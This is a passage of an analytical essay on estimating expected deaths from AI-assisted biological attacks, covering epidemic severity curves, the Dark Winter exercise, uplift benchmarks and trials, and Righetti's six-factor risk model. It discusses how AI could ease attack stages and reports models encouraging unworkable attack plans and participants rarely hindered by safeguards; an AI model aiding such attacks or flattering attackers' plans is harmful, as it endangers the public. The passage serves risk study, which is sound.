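One epidemic in ten would then kill more than a million people, and one in a hundred more than 100 million. Truncating the distribution rules out tolls above some cap and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100%. With this exponent, the mean of the truncated distribution is the square root of the product of 10,000 and the cap.

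| Largest possible toll | Median toll | Mean toll | Epidemics that kill over 1 million | Their share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 38,000 | 316,000 | 7% | 71% |
| 100 million | 39,000 | 1 million | 9% | 91% |
| 1 billion | 40,000 | 3.2 million | 10% | 97% |

Raising the cap from 10 million to 1 billion makes the mean ten times as high but barely changes the median. With the higher cap, fewer than 3% of epidemics kill more than 10 million people, yet those epidemics account for about 90% of the mean. Two assessors could therefore agree almost completely about a typical epidemic and still differ tenfold on expected deaths.

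Past data would not easily settle their disagreement. Even if the higher cap were correct, there would be about a 42% chance that none of 30 recorded epidemics killed more than 10 million people.

The exponent of 0.5 makes the tail heavier than the one that Marani and colleagues found. With their 0.71, the same change in the cap would raise the mean about fourfold, from roughly 160,000 to 670,000. (These figures are lower than Righetti's because the example is not a fit to real epidemics.)

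The average also depends on how an assessor applies the cap. Glennerster and colleagues assign the probability beyond their cap to the cap itself, so an epidemic that would have been larger counts as one of the maximum size. In the example, doing this with a cap of 10 million gives a mean of about 622,000, nearly double the figure from truncation, which discards that probability. Readers therefore can't reproduce a report's average if it states only the exponent and the cap.

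Righetti uses an average of 2.5 million deaths in his own model, with a 90% interval from 100,000 to 10 million. If death tolls follow a lognormal distribution, the skewed curve his survey used by default, that interval implies a median of 1 million, so most epidemics in the model would kill fewer than 2.5 million people.

### Would a deliberate epidemic resemble a natural one?

Righetti considers natural pandemics a good proxy for the severity of deliberate ones. He acknowledges that attackers might choose the pathogen that is easiest to make rather than the most severe one, but points out that they would be trying to cause harm, which makes the mildest outcomes less likely.

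A deliberate release may also do less damage because the historical record contains only diseases that had already spread among people, whereas a released pathogen might not spread at all. Righetti accounts for this separately by giving a release about a 20% chance of killing at least 10,000 people, with an interval from 10% to 40%, and applying the average of 2.5 million deaths only to those cases. This works out to about 500,000 deaths per release, plus any from smaller outbreaks. Applying the 2.5 million to every release would overstate the toll about fivefold.

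The 20% figure is also uncertain. Righetti bases it largely on private conversations, and the experts and superforecasters in his survey split into two camps on a closely related question.

Medicine has also improved since 1945, when the data behind the severity curve end. Doctors now have antibiotics, intensive care and much faster ways to develop vaccines. Forecasters, particularly subject-matter experts, thought human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100 million people were far less likely than the curve implies. Righetti suggests this may be because a pathogen that deadly would be very hard to design.

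On the other side, the natural record can't establish a ceiling for what people might eventually design, because it includes only what has emerged without anybody intending it. In a second scenario, in which AI or other technology also helps with discovery, Righetti raises the average from 2.5 million to 10 million deaths and the top of the interval from 10 million to 100 million. These figures are his judgements, which no epidemic data could confirm.

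The comparison therefore seems reasonable for the risk that the developer in the opening example tested for, that more people gain access to known skills. It is much weaker for a model that extends what experts can do. The natural record also does not cover non-contagious agents, for which an average of millions of deaths would be badly misleading.

### How a worst case becomes an expectation

Planners often study severe attacks to find out whether the authorities could cope. In June 2001 several American research institutes ran Dark Winter, an exercise in which former senior officials played the National Security Council during a fictional smallpox attack. Towards the end, the organisers told the players that without effective containment the outbreak could reach 3 million cases and 1 million deaths.

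In *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005), Milton Leitenberg, an arms control specialist at the University of Maryland, objected that the exercise's designers had assumed a much higher rate of spread than historical outbreaks supported. The assumption matters because doubling the number of people each patient infects produces 16 times as many cases in the fourth round of infection. Leitenberg thought exercises of this kind had helped to exaggerate the threat.

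Tara O'Toole and two colleagues, who planned the exercise, had already defended the rate in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (2002), explaining that they took it from the past European outbreaks they considered closest to the exercise's scenario. They wanted to show senior officials what decisions they would face, and the million deaths was a projection of what could happen if the response failed.

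That is a good defence of the exercise, since a mild outbreak would have revealed little about how a government copes under pressure. It doesn't justify using a million deaths as the expected toll of an attack. The number came with conditions, and repeating it without them treats a test of the response as a forecast. Those conditions have also changed since 2001. Many countries now stockpile smallpox vaccine, as Righetti notes, so the projection would be out of date even if it had been accurate then.

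The size of the mistake is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose a successful attack has a 90% chance of killing 100 people, a 9% chance of killing 10,000 and a 1% chance of killing a million. Expected deaths are 90 + 900 + 10,000, or 10,990. Someone who uses the worst case overstates them about 91 times. But someone who dismisses the worst case as unrealistic gets 990 and understates them elevenfold. The worst case belongs in the estimate, multiplied by its probability. (How much extra weight a cautious decision-maker should give it is a separate question.)

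An analyst can also model a worst case unintentionally, by choosing a pessimistic value for each input out of caution. If there are four independent inputs, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being as bad as the chosen value or worse, the chance that all four are that bad is one in 10,000.

### Separating the story from the estimate

Carpenter and colleagues propose dividing the work in a way that would make this error less likely. One team would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, and a separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate how probable each one is and how much damage it would do. The two teams would repeat the process, and decision-makers would receive a summary. American insurers already do part of this, because a federal programme requires them to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks.

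The separation matters because detail makes a story more convincing but less probable, since each added event also has to happen. Carpenter and colleagues nevertheless want detailed scenarios because a bare outline gives underwriters little to analyse, and they argue that putting probabilities on implausible stories can reduce excessive pessimism as well as complacency. But underwriters have thousands of past claims to use when pricing car accidents and none for an epidemic attack, and the method can't supply that missing data.

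Righetti asked six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters to review his model. Their typical 90% interval covered about one order of magnitude for the number of people able to carry out an attack, two for the yearly chance of an epidemic and three for expected deaths. Their median answers were close to his own, but they had read a draft of his reasoning first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

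The form of the question can also change the answer. Righetti gave his reviewers an invented distribution in which an epidemic has a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. The mean is about 1.05 million (his text gives 1.4 million, apparently by mistake). An expert who focuses mainly on the more likely outcomes might give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which implies a mean of only about 0.4 million. A range of 100,000 to 10 million implies a mean of 2.7 million, because a lognormal curve extends well beyond the top of the range. Cutting that curve off at 10 million lowers the mean to 1.7 million.

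As a simple check, Righetti suggests asking directly for the worst case and its probability. Here the answer would be a 10% chance of 10 million deaths, which contributes 1 million to the mean and accounts for nearly all of it.

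## Measuring how much AI systems help

The number of attempts and the deaths per success depend mostly on factors outside the AI system. The system's contribution is easier to study, because researchers can give people a model and see what they do with it. Researchers can't study this in real attacks, so they test something safer and then judge how far the results would apply to an attack.

The table orders the main kinds of evidence by their distance from real harm, starting with the furthest.

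| Evidence | Who does the task | Usual comparison | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question benchmarks | The model alone | Human experts' scores | Whether a person could use the answers |
| Written-plan studies | People with a model | People with only the internet, or with another model | Whether the plan would work |
| Computer-based novice trials | People with a model | People with only the internet | Practical skill, materials and equipment |
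| Laboratory trials | People with a model, working with real samples | People with only the internet | Intent, obtaining materials, secrecy, and everything after the laboratory |

All of these except benchmarks can be uplift trials, which are experiments that compare people with and without an AI system on the same tasks.

### Question benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which many developers use, has 322 questions about what to do when laboratory work goes wrong. About three dozen leading experts each took parts of it and averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. By May 2026 the latest models scored 55% to 61% with no human help.

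*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review of eight developers' evaluations for the research group Epoch AI, argues that benchmarks are better at ruling out risk than at establishing it. A model that scores badly probably adds little risk, but one that scores well may or may not be useful to someone doing laboratory work. Benchmarks also go out of date quickly. By mid-2025, models had close to perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests, so those tests could no longer distinguish a good model from a better one.

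Researchers have responded with harder tests. *LABBench2* (2026) introduces more than 1,900 tasks to succeed an older benchmark, LAB-Bench, after models reached near-perfect or superhuman scores on parts of it. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a similarly named project from the start-up Gamow Labs, has 20 tasks built from the real records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories. An AI agent sees the records up to the point where the scientists had to decide what to do, and must choose the next step. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. Each agent tried each task only once. The criteria are based on what the laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a sensible alternative.

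Older tests may use material that is too tidy. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in November 2026, suggests that charts and images selected for scientific papers may lack the ambiguity of everyday results. These newer benchmarks cover ordinary science rather than weapons, but they suggest that a model can beat experts at answering questions and still miss most of what matters in messy evidence.

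### Studies of written plans

In a written-plan study, people plan a hypothetical attack and experts grade the plans. In an early example from RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) gave some teams a language model and internet access, and gave others only internet access. They found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the study used models from 2023.

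Anthropic later used plans of this kind in a trial of Claude Opus 4. It measured uplift as a multiple of the internet-only group's score, which was 25%, and set the level for "significant additional risk" at five times that score. Ho and Berg point out that this threshold would be 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%. Anthropic didn't publish the range of possible scores or the grading scheme, so outsiders could not tell what the threshold meant.

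The company has since run trials with biology PhDs. Hindustan Times reports that those using its Opus and Mythos models worked much faster than those with only the internet, and wrote better protocols for complex experiments. Yet every protocol contained errors that would have made it fail. When experts used Mythos to plan a catastrophic attack, even the best plans were flawed, and the models tended to encourage unworkable ideas instead of pointing out their problems.

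A plan's grade can improve a great deal while its chance of working stays at zero. Suppose a plan has ten errors, any one of which would make it fail. An AI system that removes eight of them has not yet helped the attacker succeed, but it has made the next improvement far more important, because removing the last two would make the plan workable. An assessor who counts only workable plans would have no warning of this.

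Reflection AI instead compared its open-weight Beam model with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. In a small trial, novices wrote plans using one of the two models, and graders checked the plans for 14 features that a workable one would need. The Beam group had fewer submissions that scored above zero and a lower top score. This supports the company's claim about marginal risk, as far as a small sample can. The trial does not show how much either model helps compared with the internet alone, because no group had only the internet.

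### A computer-based trial with novices

Earlier uplift studies often had only 8 to 10 participants and tested a single model. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited 57 novices and gave those in the AI condition several models from mid-2025. Ten of them had no science background and worked on many questions over two months, alternating between using the models and using only the internet. The other 47 had science backgrounds and programming experience, and typically did one long task each, with or without the models. The tasks came from eight benchmarks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

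AI raised the novices' accuracy roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to over 17%. The "4.16× more accurate" in the paper's summary is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an accuracy of 5% corresponds to odds of about 0.053. Multiplying that by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, or an accuracy of about 18%. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is far enough above 1 that chance is a poor explanation.

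On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 5% for novices without it and 22% for experts. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so the comparison with experts may overstate the novices' ability. The models often scored higher on their own than novices did using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49% and novices using AI scored 25%, so using the model's score to estimate how well novices would do with AI would have given a figure about twice too high.

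AI made no clear difference on one of the eight benchmarks, where participants scored 53% with it and 58% without it. The researchers suspect this was because they had given everyone the key published paper for that task. If they are right, some of the uplift on other tasks came from finding the right source quickly, which would help an attacker less if they already had that source. The evidence is weak, though, because participants did not receive part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

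Zhang and colleagues also report that about 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, and they conclude that safeguards hardly hinder misuse. That conclusion seems too strong, because some of the questions came from general science benchmarks, which a filter would have little reason to block, and a lack of complaints doesn't show that participants tested the safeguards.

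### The laboratory trial

The largest trial with real laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), began in June 2025. It randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks with low-risk materials. Together, the tasks stand in for the work of producing a virus. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models but no technical instruction. The models' safety classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were switched off. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

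Before the trial, the team chose completion of three core tasks as the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI did this (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The other results were more favourable to AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The largest gap, 68.8% against 55.3%, was just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, the gap on that task was 79.7% against 62.5%, which was significant. But one significant result among several comparisons is weak evidence, and excluding dropouts can upset the balance that random assignment creates. More persuasively, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

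Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues decided afterwards to combine the evidence from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true multiplier lies in that range and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least a little. The estimate for completing all three core tasks is slightly lower, at 1.32.

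Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Participants who used the models more heavily did no better on the one task where the team could check this. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

### What the null result excludes

A null result doesn't mean that AI had no effect. It means that the trial could not distinguish the effect from zero, so the useful question is how large an effect it could have missed. A simple 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups is

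**(4/77 − 5/76) ± 1.96 × √(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76)**

The difference is −1.4 percentage points and the margin is about 7.5 points, so the interval runs from −8.8 to +6.1 points. The simple formula is rough with only nine successes in total. Newcombe's method, which is more accurate for small counts, gives about −10 to +7 points. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI did not raise the average novice's completion rate on these tasks by 10 points or more, but it is compatible with a rise of 5 points.

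That excludes the gain many people had expected. Specialists and superforecasters had predicted that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it, a gain of 15 points. The trial team had planned for a larger gain, from 18.8% to 40.4%.

The forecasters predicted that AI would raise the share of novices who finish from 12% to 27%, a 2.25-fold increase. The trial does not exclude a ratio that large, since the 95% confidence interval for the observed ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would finish, but they may or may not have been wrong about how much AI multiplies the chance of finishing.

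The trial was so imprecise because few participants completed the core tasks. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only 36% of the time. Rarer outcomes need far larger trials. In the opening example, AI doubled an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual level of significance, researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, explains that a team of four needed more than a year for the 153-person trial, and that skilled staff were harder to find than money (METR, 2026). Assessors are therefore unlikely ever to measure an attack's overall chance of success directly. They have to measure parts of the work that people complete more often, and combine the results.

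### Later models, longer efforts and more skilled users

The trial tested models from mid-2025. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, reviewed participants' laboratory notes and conversations with the models. It found that the models had often given wrong advice, including serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. It concludes that trials with newer models could find more uplift. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, had also told Hindustan Times that the models gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

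This weakens the case for applying the null result to today's models, but it doesn't show what a new trial would find. Nobody can know whether the participants who followed bad advice would have succeeded with good advice, and some would presumably have failed at the bench anyway. If a model gives the right answer in a later test, it can avoid the mistake, but a novice would still have to ask the right question and carry out the answer.

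No laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have reported results by early November 2026. Hindustan Times reported in May that the team behind the first trial planned a follow-up for later in the year, and Reflection AI says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage. Trial results also lag behind model releases. The team took six months to publish the first trial, and four frontier models with better biological abilities came out in that time.

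A real attacker might also work for longer than eight weeks and be more determined than a paid volunteer. Extra time would probably raise success in both groups, but it could widen or narrow the gap between them. The gap might narrow if AI mainly helps people get started, because those without it could eventually catch up, but it might grow if AI mainly keeps people from giving up.

The trial's largest omission is more skilled users. It excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods, but Righetti estimates that people with doctorates in laboratory biology account for about two-thirds of expected attempts. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed veterans of Cold War weapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. By the same reasoning, a trained scientist would catch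 more of the errors and might gain more from the same model, but an expert also needs less help. Torres says there are still no good data on whether AI makes the most difference for experienced laboratory workers or for people who are especially good at using AI.

Other features of the trial could make it overstate the help an attacker would get. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, they worked openly, and some tasks were simpler than their real counterparts. The models also ran with their classifiers off, so the result applies more directly to open-weight models than to a chatbot that uses them.

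### Ratios and percentage points

Reports of uplift often give only a multiple, such as "1.4 times", which is hard to interpret without the starting rate. The table gives four changes in both forms.

| Change | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks, 5% to 17% | 3.4 | +12 points |
| Success on one laboratory task, 55.3% to 68.8% | 1.25 | +13.5 points |
| Completion of the core laboratory tasks, 6.6% to 5.2% | 0.79 | −1.4 points |
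| An invented attack's chance of success, 0.4% to 0.5% | 1.25 | +0.1 points |

The same ratio of 1.25 corresponds to 13 or 14 more successes per hundred people on the laboratory task, but only one more success per thousand attempts in the invented attack. A developer could make the attack result sound alarming by quoting the ratio or reassuring by quoting the difference. The formula for expected deaths uses the chance of success with and without AI, so a ratio is useful only alongside its baseline.

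Neither the percentage-point increase nor the ratio measured in a test can safely be applied to an attack. Adding 13.5 percentage points to a 0.4% chance of success would give 13.9%, making the attack 35 times as likely to succeed based on one laboratory task. Applying the ratio gives 0.5%, which seems more plausible but assumes that AI helps in the same proportion with everything else the attacker has to do.

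### Why a gain at one stage may not carry through

Perfecting one stage of an attack adds little to the overall chance of success while another stage remains difficult. If an attack has three stages with success chances of 80%, 10% and 5%, each assuming the previous stage succeeded, the overall chance is 0.4%. Making the first stage certain would raise it only to 0.5%.

This is the best reason not to treat a high test score as a measure of danger, but it is a weaker reason if AI helps at the difficult stages. Doubling the chance of success at either one would double the overall chance, to 0.8%. Small improvements at every stage also compound. Making the first stage certain and doubling the chances at the other two gives 1 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, five times the original figure.

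The multiplication also assumes that each stage has only one route through it. In their work on cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues explain that when an attacker can use either of two routes, the chance of getting through is one minus the chance that both fail. If AI opened a second, independent route past the stage with a 0.05 chance, and that route worked 20% of the time, the chance of passing the stage would rise to 1 − 0.95 × 0.8, or 24%, and the overall chance would rise from 0.4% to 1.9%. A test built around the original route would not detect this change.

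Automation could have an even larger effect, because it may remove a human weakness instead of just reducing it. If automated equipment could reliably complete the stage that has a 0.1 chance of success, the attack's overall chance would rise to 4%, ten times the original. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to estimate what people could do with models connected to laboratory automation tools.

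AI can also help by making each try faster, even if it doesn't make any single try more likely to succeed. Suppose a stage works 5% of the time and each try takes two months. Someone who keeps trying for a year gets six tries and has a 26% chance of at least one success. If AI cut the time to one month, they would get twelve tries and a 46% chance. These figures assume that the tries are independent, but someone who has misunderstood the problem will probably keep making the same mistake, so the real chances are probably lower. In the laboratory trial, people with AI succeeded at one task about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts.

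The trial also shows why the stage probabilities have to be conditional. Active Site, the non-profit that ran it, reports in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that 69%, 16% and 18% of the AI group succeeded at the three core tasks. Multiplying those shares predicts that 2% would complete all three, but 5.2% did. In the group without AI, the shares were 55%, 18% and 12%, which predict that 1.2% would complete all three, but 6.6% did. People who succeeded at one task were evidently more likely than average to succeed at the others, partly because one task was open only to those who had already passed another. An assessor who multiplied the average rates would have underestimated the baseline more than fivefold and concluded that AI raised the completion rate, when the observed rate was lower with AI.

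### Critics of the evidence

Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that there is "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between receiving a synthesised answer and trying, probably unsuccessfully, to find the pieces yourself. Early sceptics had argued that a chatbot could only repeat what a search engine would find. The computer-based trial supports Götting, since its control group could use the whole internet and still got about 95% of the answers wrong.

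Peppin and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, made a more careful sceptical case. They argued that anyone claiming that AI increases biological risk needs both a sound account of how it would do so and a robust way of testing that account. They reviewed research on language models and biological design tools, found it immature, often speculative and lacking in transparency, and concluded that the models of the time did not pose an immediate risk.

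Their standard still seems right, but their conclusion is dated. It relied on studies of much weaker models and came before novices with AI outscored experts on a virology test. The evidence has also improved in the way they wanted, with larger samples, control groups and a laboratory trial registered in advance. That trial supports their doubts about novices more than it supports the fears of those who were most worried. The public evidence on design tools, and on how much AI helps trained scientists, remains about as thin as they described.

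Ho and Berg found that, apart from the published benchmarks, developers disclosed so little about their evaluations that outsiders mostly had to take the results on trust. Secrecy about dangerous details explained some of this, but not omissions such as the range of possible scores. Four of the eight developers had published no biological evaluations, and because companies used different private tests, nobody could compare models across companies. The evaluations also did not properly test hands-on skill or access to equipment, which sceptics consider the two most important obstacles.

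Even so, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in tightening its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The evaluations did not show that the model could help an amateur build a weapon, but they could not rule it out, and better evidence would take time. The argument depends on how burdensome the safeguards are, because uncertainty more easily justifies a filter that inconveniences few people than withholding a model from everyone.

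Some of these gaps have since narrowed. The laboratory trial tested hands-on skill, though not access to equipment. SecureBio has reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which Homeland Security News Wire's *OUR PICKS* lists as the first external review of its kind. A reviewer with the full report can check the grading schemes and score ranges that the public does not see. Comparisons between companies remain difficult, as GovAI found in October 2026. Ho and Berg expected even good laboratory trials to leave room for argument, because a task can be too easy and a trial too short at the same time.

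## Combining the estimates into expected deaths

Righetti combines attempts, success and deaths in one model. It covers only epidemics caused by an individual or a group of up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. He defines an epidemic as an outbreak of a contagious pathogen that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. The model leaves out larger groups, states and non-contagious agents, so its total covers only part of the biological risk.

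### The six factors

The model multiplies six factors. The first four multiplied together give the number of attempts a year by people able to succeed, the fifth is the chance that an attempt causes an epidemic, and the sixth is the number of deaths if it does. The table gives the model's central values for a world without advanced AI.

| Factor | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else | Available evidence, in Righetti's view |
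|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with the training and money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | High |
| Share able to do the laboratory work | 20% | 1% | 0.05% | Low |
| Share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% | Medium |
| Attempts a year per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Low |
| Chance that an attempt causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | Low |
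| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | High |

The number of people is the easiest factor to estimate. About 2,600 Americans a year earn a relevant doctorate. Righetti scaled this up to the whole working-age population, removed people who could not afford the project, and extrapolated to the rest of the world. That gave about 100,000 PhDs, which he raised to 150,000 after checking private sources.

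Experts disagree much more about the share of people able to do the laboratory work. Some he interviewed thought that even a biology PhD would struggle outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could manage. An earlier panel of 12 experts put the chance at 55–75% for highly skilled people and 0–5% for novices. A larger survey implied about 11% for PhDs and 1% for science graduates. Estimates based on error rates in other technical work, such as surgery, were 13% and 0.02%. His choices of 20% and 1% are within these ranges, but another assessor could defend a figure several times higher or lower.

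These shares also depend on how soon people give up. From past terrorist plots and the survey, Righetti estimates that about a third of attackers who put in a month of effort would still be trying after three months, and 8% after a year. He compared these estimates with how long people stick to diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions. The survey's forecasts imply that about 85% of the science graduates who succeeded would have worked for at least six months. Most attackers would have given up by then, so he concludes that AI would need to help novices substantially within three to six months to have a large effect.

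To bound the chance of overcoming the practical obstacles, he looked at crimes that seemed harder or easier. Only 2 of 32 post-war plots against American presidents injured their target, which suggests a lower bound of about 6%. In a study of 23 sophisticated heists, 18 succeeded, suggesting an upper bound of 78%. He then adjusted his estimate because people who can do the laboratory work are probably more capable than the average criminal.

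His report is inconsistent about the result of that adjustment. The text gives 50% for science graduates, but the tables use 26% or 33%. Some tables label the figure as the share who would be caught, although he uses it in his calculations as the share who would not be caught. Using 50% for everyone without a PhD would nearly double the final risk in the AI scenario.

The 20% chance of an epidemic comes from three rough guesses, 40%, 50% and 80%, which multiply to 16%. The "high" rating for the evidence on deaths seems generous, given how little data there is on the largest epidemics.

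### The AI scenario

Righetti asks what would follow if a hypothetical future AI system passed two tests and nobody added safeguards. The first is a randomised trial in which the system raises the share of science graduates who can complete a demanding laboratory task from 1% to 11% within three months. In the second, science graduates use the system to write attack plans, and a panel of judges gives the plans an average score of 7 out of 9. In an earlier RAND study, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5.

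Nobody has shown that a system passes the first test, and the laboratory trial in the previous section is evidence against a gain that large from mid-2025 models.

In the model, the laboratory share rises to 11% for science graduates, 40% for PhDs and 1% for everyone else. Righetti also doubles the rate of attempts for everyone except PhDs, because more people might try if they expected to succeed. He leaves the share who overcome practical obstacles unchanged, even though the second test is about planning. He assumes the AI system's help roughly cancels out the lower average ability of the newly capable people.

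Multiplying his central values gives the following results.

| Group | Capable people, without AI | Capable people, with AI | Attempts a year, without AI | Attempts a year, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 19,500 | 39,000 | 0.0059 | 0.0117 |
| Science graduates | 52,000 | 572,000 | 0.0016 | 0.0343 |
| Everyone else | 26,000 | 520,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0104 |
| Total | 97,500 | 1,131,000 | 0.0077 | 0.0564 |

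With a 20% chance that an attempt causes an epidemic, the yearly probability rises from 0.15% to 1.13%. Righetti's simulation gives almost the same result, a rise from 0.15% to 1.05%, with capable people increasing from 89,000 to 981,000. (The group totals quoted earlier, such as 100,000 science graduates, are higher, apparently because they are averages of skewed distributions.)

In the simulation, the number of capable people rises elevenfold but the probability of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because nearly all the newly capable people are science graduates or members of the general public, and he assumes that they are less inclined to attack than PhDs. The average rate of attempts in the table falls from about 0.08 to 0.05 per million capable people, even though he doubled the rate for two of the three groups. If all three groups had been equally inclined to attack throughout, the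 probability would also have risen about elevenfold.

About a third of this increase comes from the hypothetical trial result, and the rest comes from Righetti's judgements about what else would happen if a trial found such a result. If the only change were that 11% of science graduates could do the laboratory work, the probability would rise from 0.15% to about 0.47%. Adding the assumed help to PhDs and everyone else brings it to 0.68%, and doubling the rate of attempts brings it to 1.13%. Righetti's judgements are reasonable, but a developer whose model passed the test could fairly dispute them.

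He also tested how the factors interact. Raising only the graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% leaves the central estimate below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising only their rate of attempts to one per million leaves it below 33,000. Making both changes raises it above 100,000. An assessor who measures ability carefully but assumes intent stays fixed could therefore miss much of the risk.

His second scenario adds help with discovery. The probability of an epidemic rises only a little further, to 1.3% a year, but the central estimate of deaths rises to 52,000 because the average epidemic is four times as deadly. Raising the maximum harm can therefore add many expected deaths even when the probability of an epidemic barely changes.

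### Why 0.15% times 2.5 million is not 2,000

Righetti reports that expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year (90% credible interval 146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). But multiplying his baseline probability (0.0015) by his average death toll (2,500,000) gives 3,750.

The difference comes from how he summarises the simulation. He gives each uncertain input a range of possible values. The simulation draws one value from each range and multiplies them to get one possible figure for expected deaths a year, and it repeats this 100,000 times. The 2,000 is the median of those results, so half are lower and half are higher. His main chart shows the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, and his discussion of the sensitivity tests calls the figure of about 2,000 a median.

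A few very large results can pull the mean far above the median, as with the tolls of individual epidemics. The 0.15% is also a median, but the 2.5 million is a mean, so their product is neither the median nor the mean of the result. His range for deaths per epidemic implies a median of about 1 million, and 0.15% of that is 1,500, which is closer to the reported figure.

"Expected deaths" normally refers to a mean, as in the basic formula, but Righetti's increase of 12,000 deaths a year is the difference between two medians. If the results follow lognormal curves with his medians and intervals, the means would be roughly 8,000 without AI and 58,000 with it, an increase of about 50,000.

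That figure is approximate, since the real curves may have a different shape. It also depends much more than the median does on the most pessimistic combinations of inputs, which are the hardest to check. Still, an assessor who accepts his inputs and wants the mean should not use 12,000. The two answers differ by a factor of four only because they use different summary statistics.

The range from 146 to 35,000 expresses uncertainty about the long-run average and does not predict deaths in a particular year. The overlap between the intervals with and without AI does not mean AI might reduce the risk in this model, because the two scenarios share unknown quantities, such as the number of deaths per epidemic. If that number is high in one scenario, it is high in the other.

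### Eleven reviewers

The six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's draft in March and April 2025. He asked them to spend about five hours on their forecasts and paid the experts $1,000 and the superforecasters $400. They entered a range for each factor and saw the model's resulting estimate. They could then give a different final answer if they thought the model had missed something, and revise it after seeing a summary of everyone's responses.

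| Estimate | Epidemic probability, without AI | Epidemic probability, with AI | Expected deaths a year, without AI | Expected deaths a year, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| All 11 reviewers (median) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| The six experts (median) | 0.2% | 0.6% | 5,000 | 7,000 |

The reviewers' medians imply an increase of 6,000 deaths a year, half of Righetti's figure. Their 90% interval for the AI scenario, from 550 to 250,000, includes his estimate. But some reviewers disagreed so strongly about particular factors that their 90% intervals did not overlap.

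The experts' median probability of an epidemic triples with AI, but their median for expected deaths rises by only 40%. An expert who tripled the probability and left deaths per epidemic unchanged would also triple expected deaths. The group medians do not have to follow this pattern, because the median for each question can come from a different expert. With only six experts, comparing each person's answers with and without AI is safer than subtracting one group median from another.

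Righetti's model uses the same 20% chance of an epidemic for all three groups, but the median reviewer thought the chance would vary with training. If PhDs are more likely than the newly capable people to cause an epidemic, the model overstates the expected deaths AI adds.

### The 2025 forecasting survey

A larger group made forecasts without seeing Righetti's estimates. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biosecurity or biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then revised their forecasts for 13 scenarios in which language models reached certain levels of ability by early 2026.

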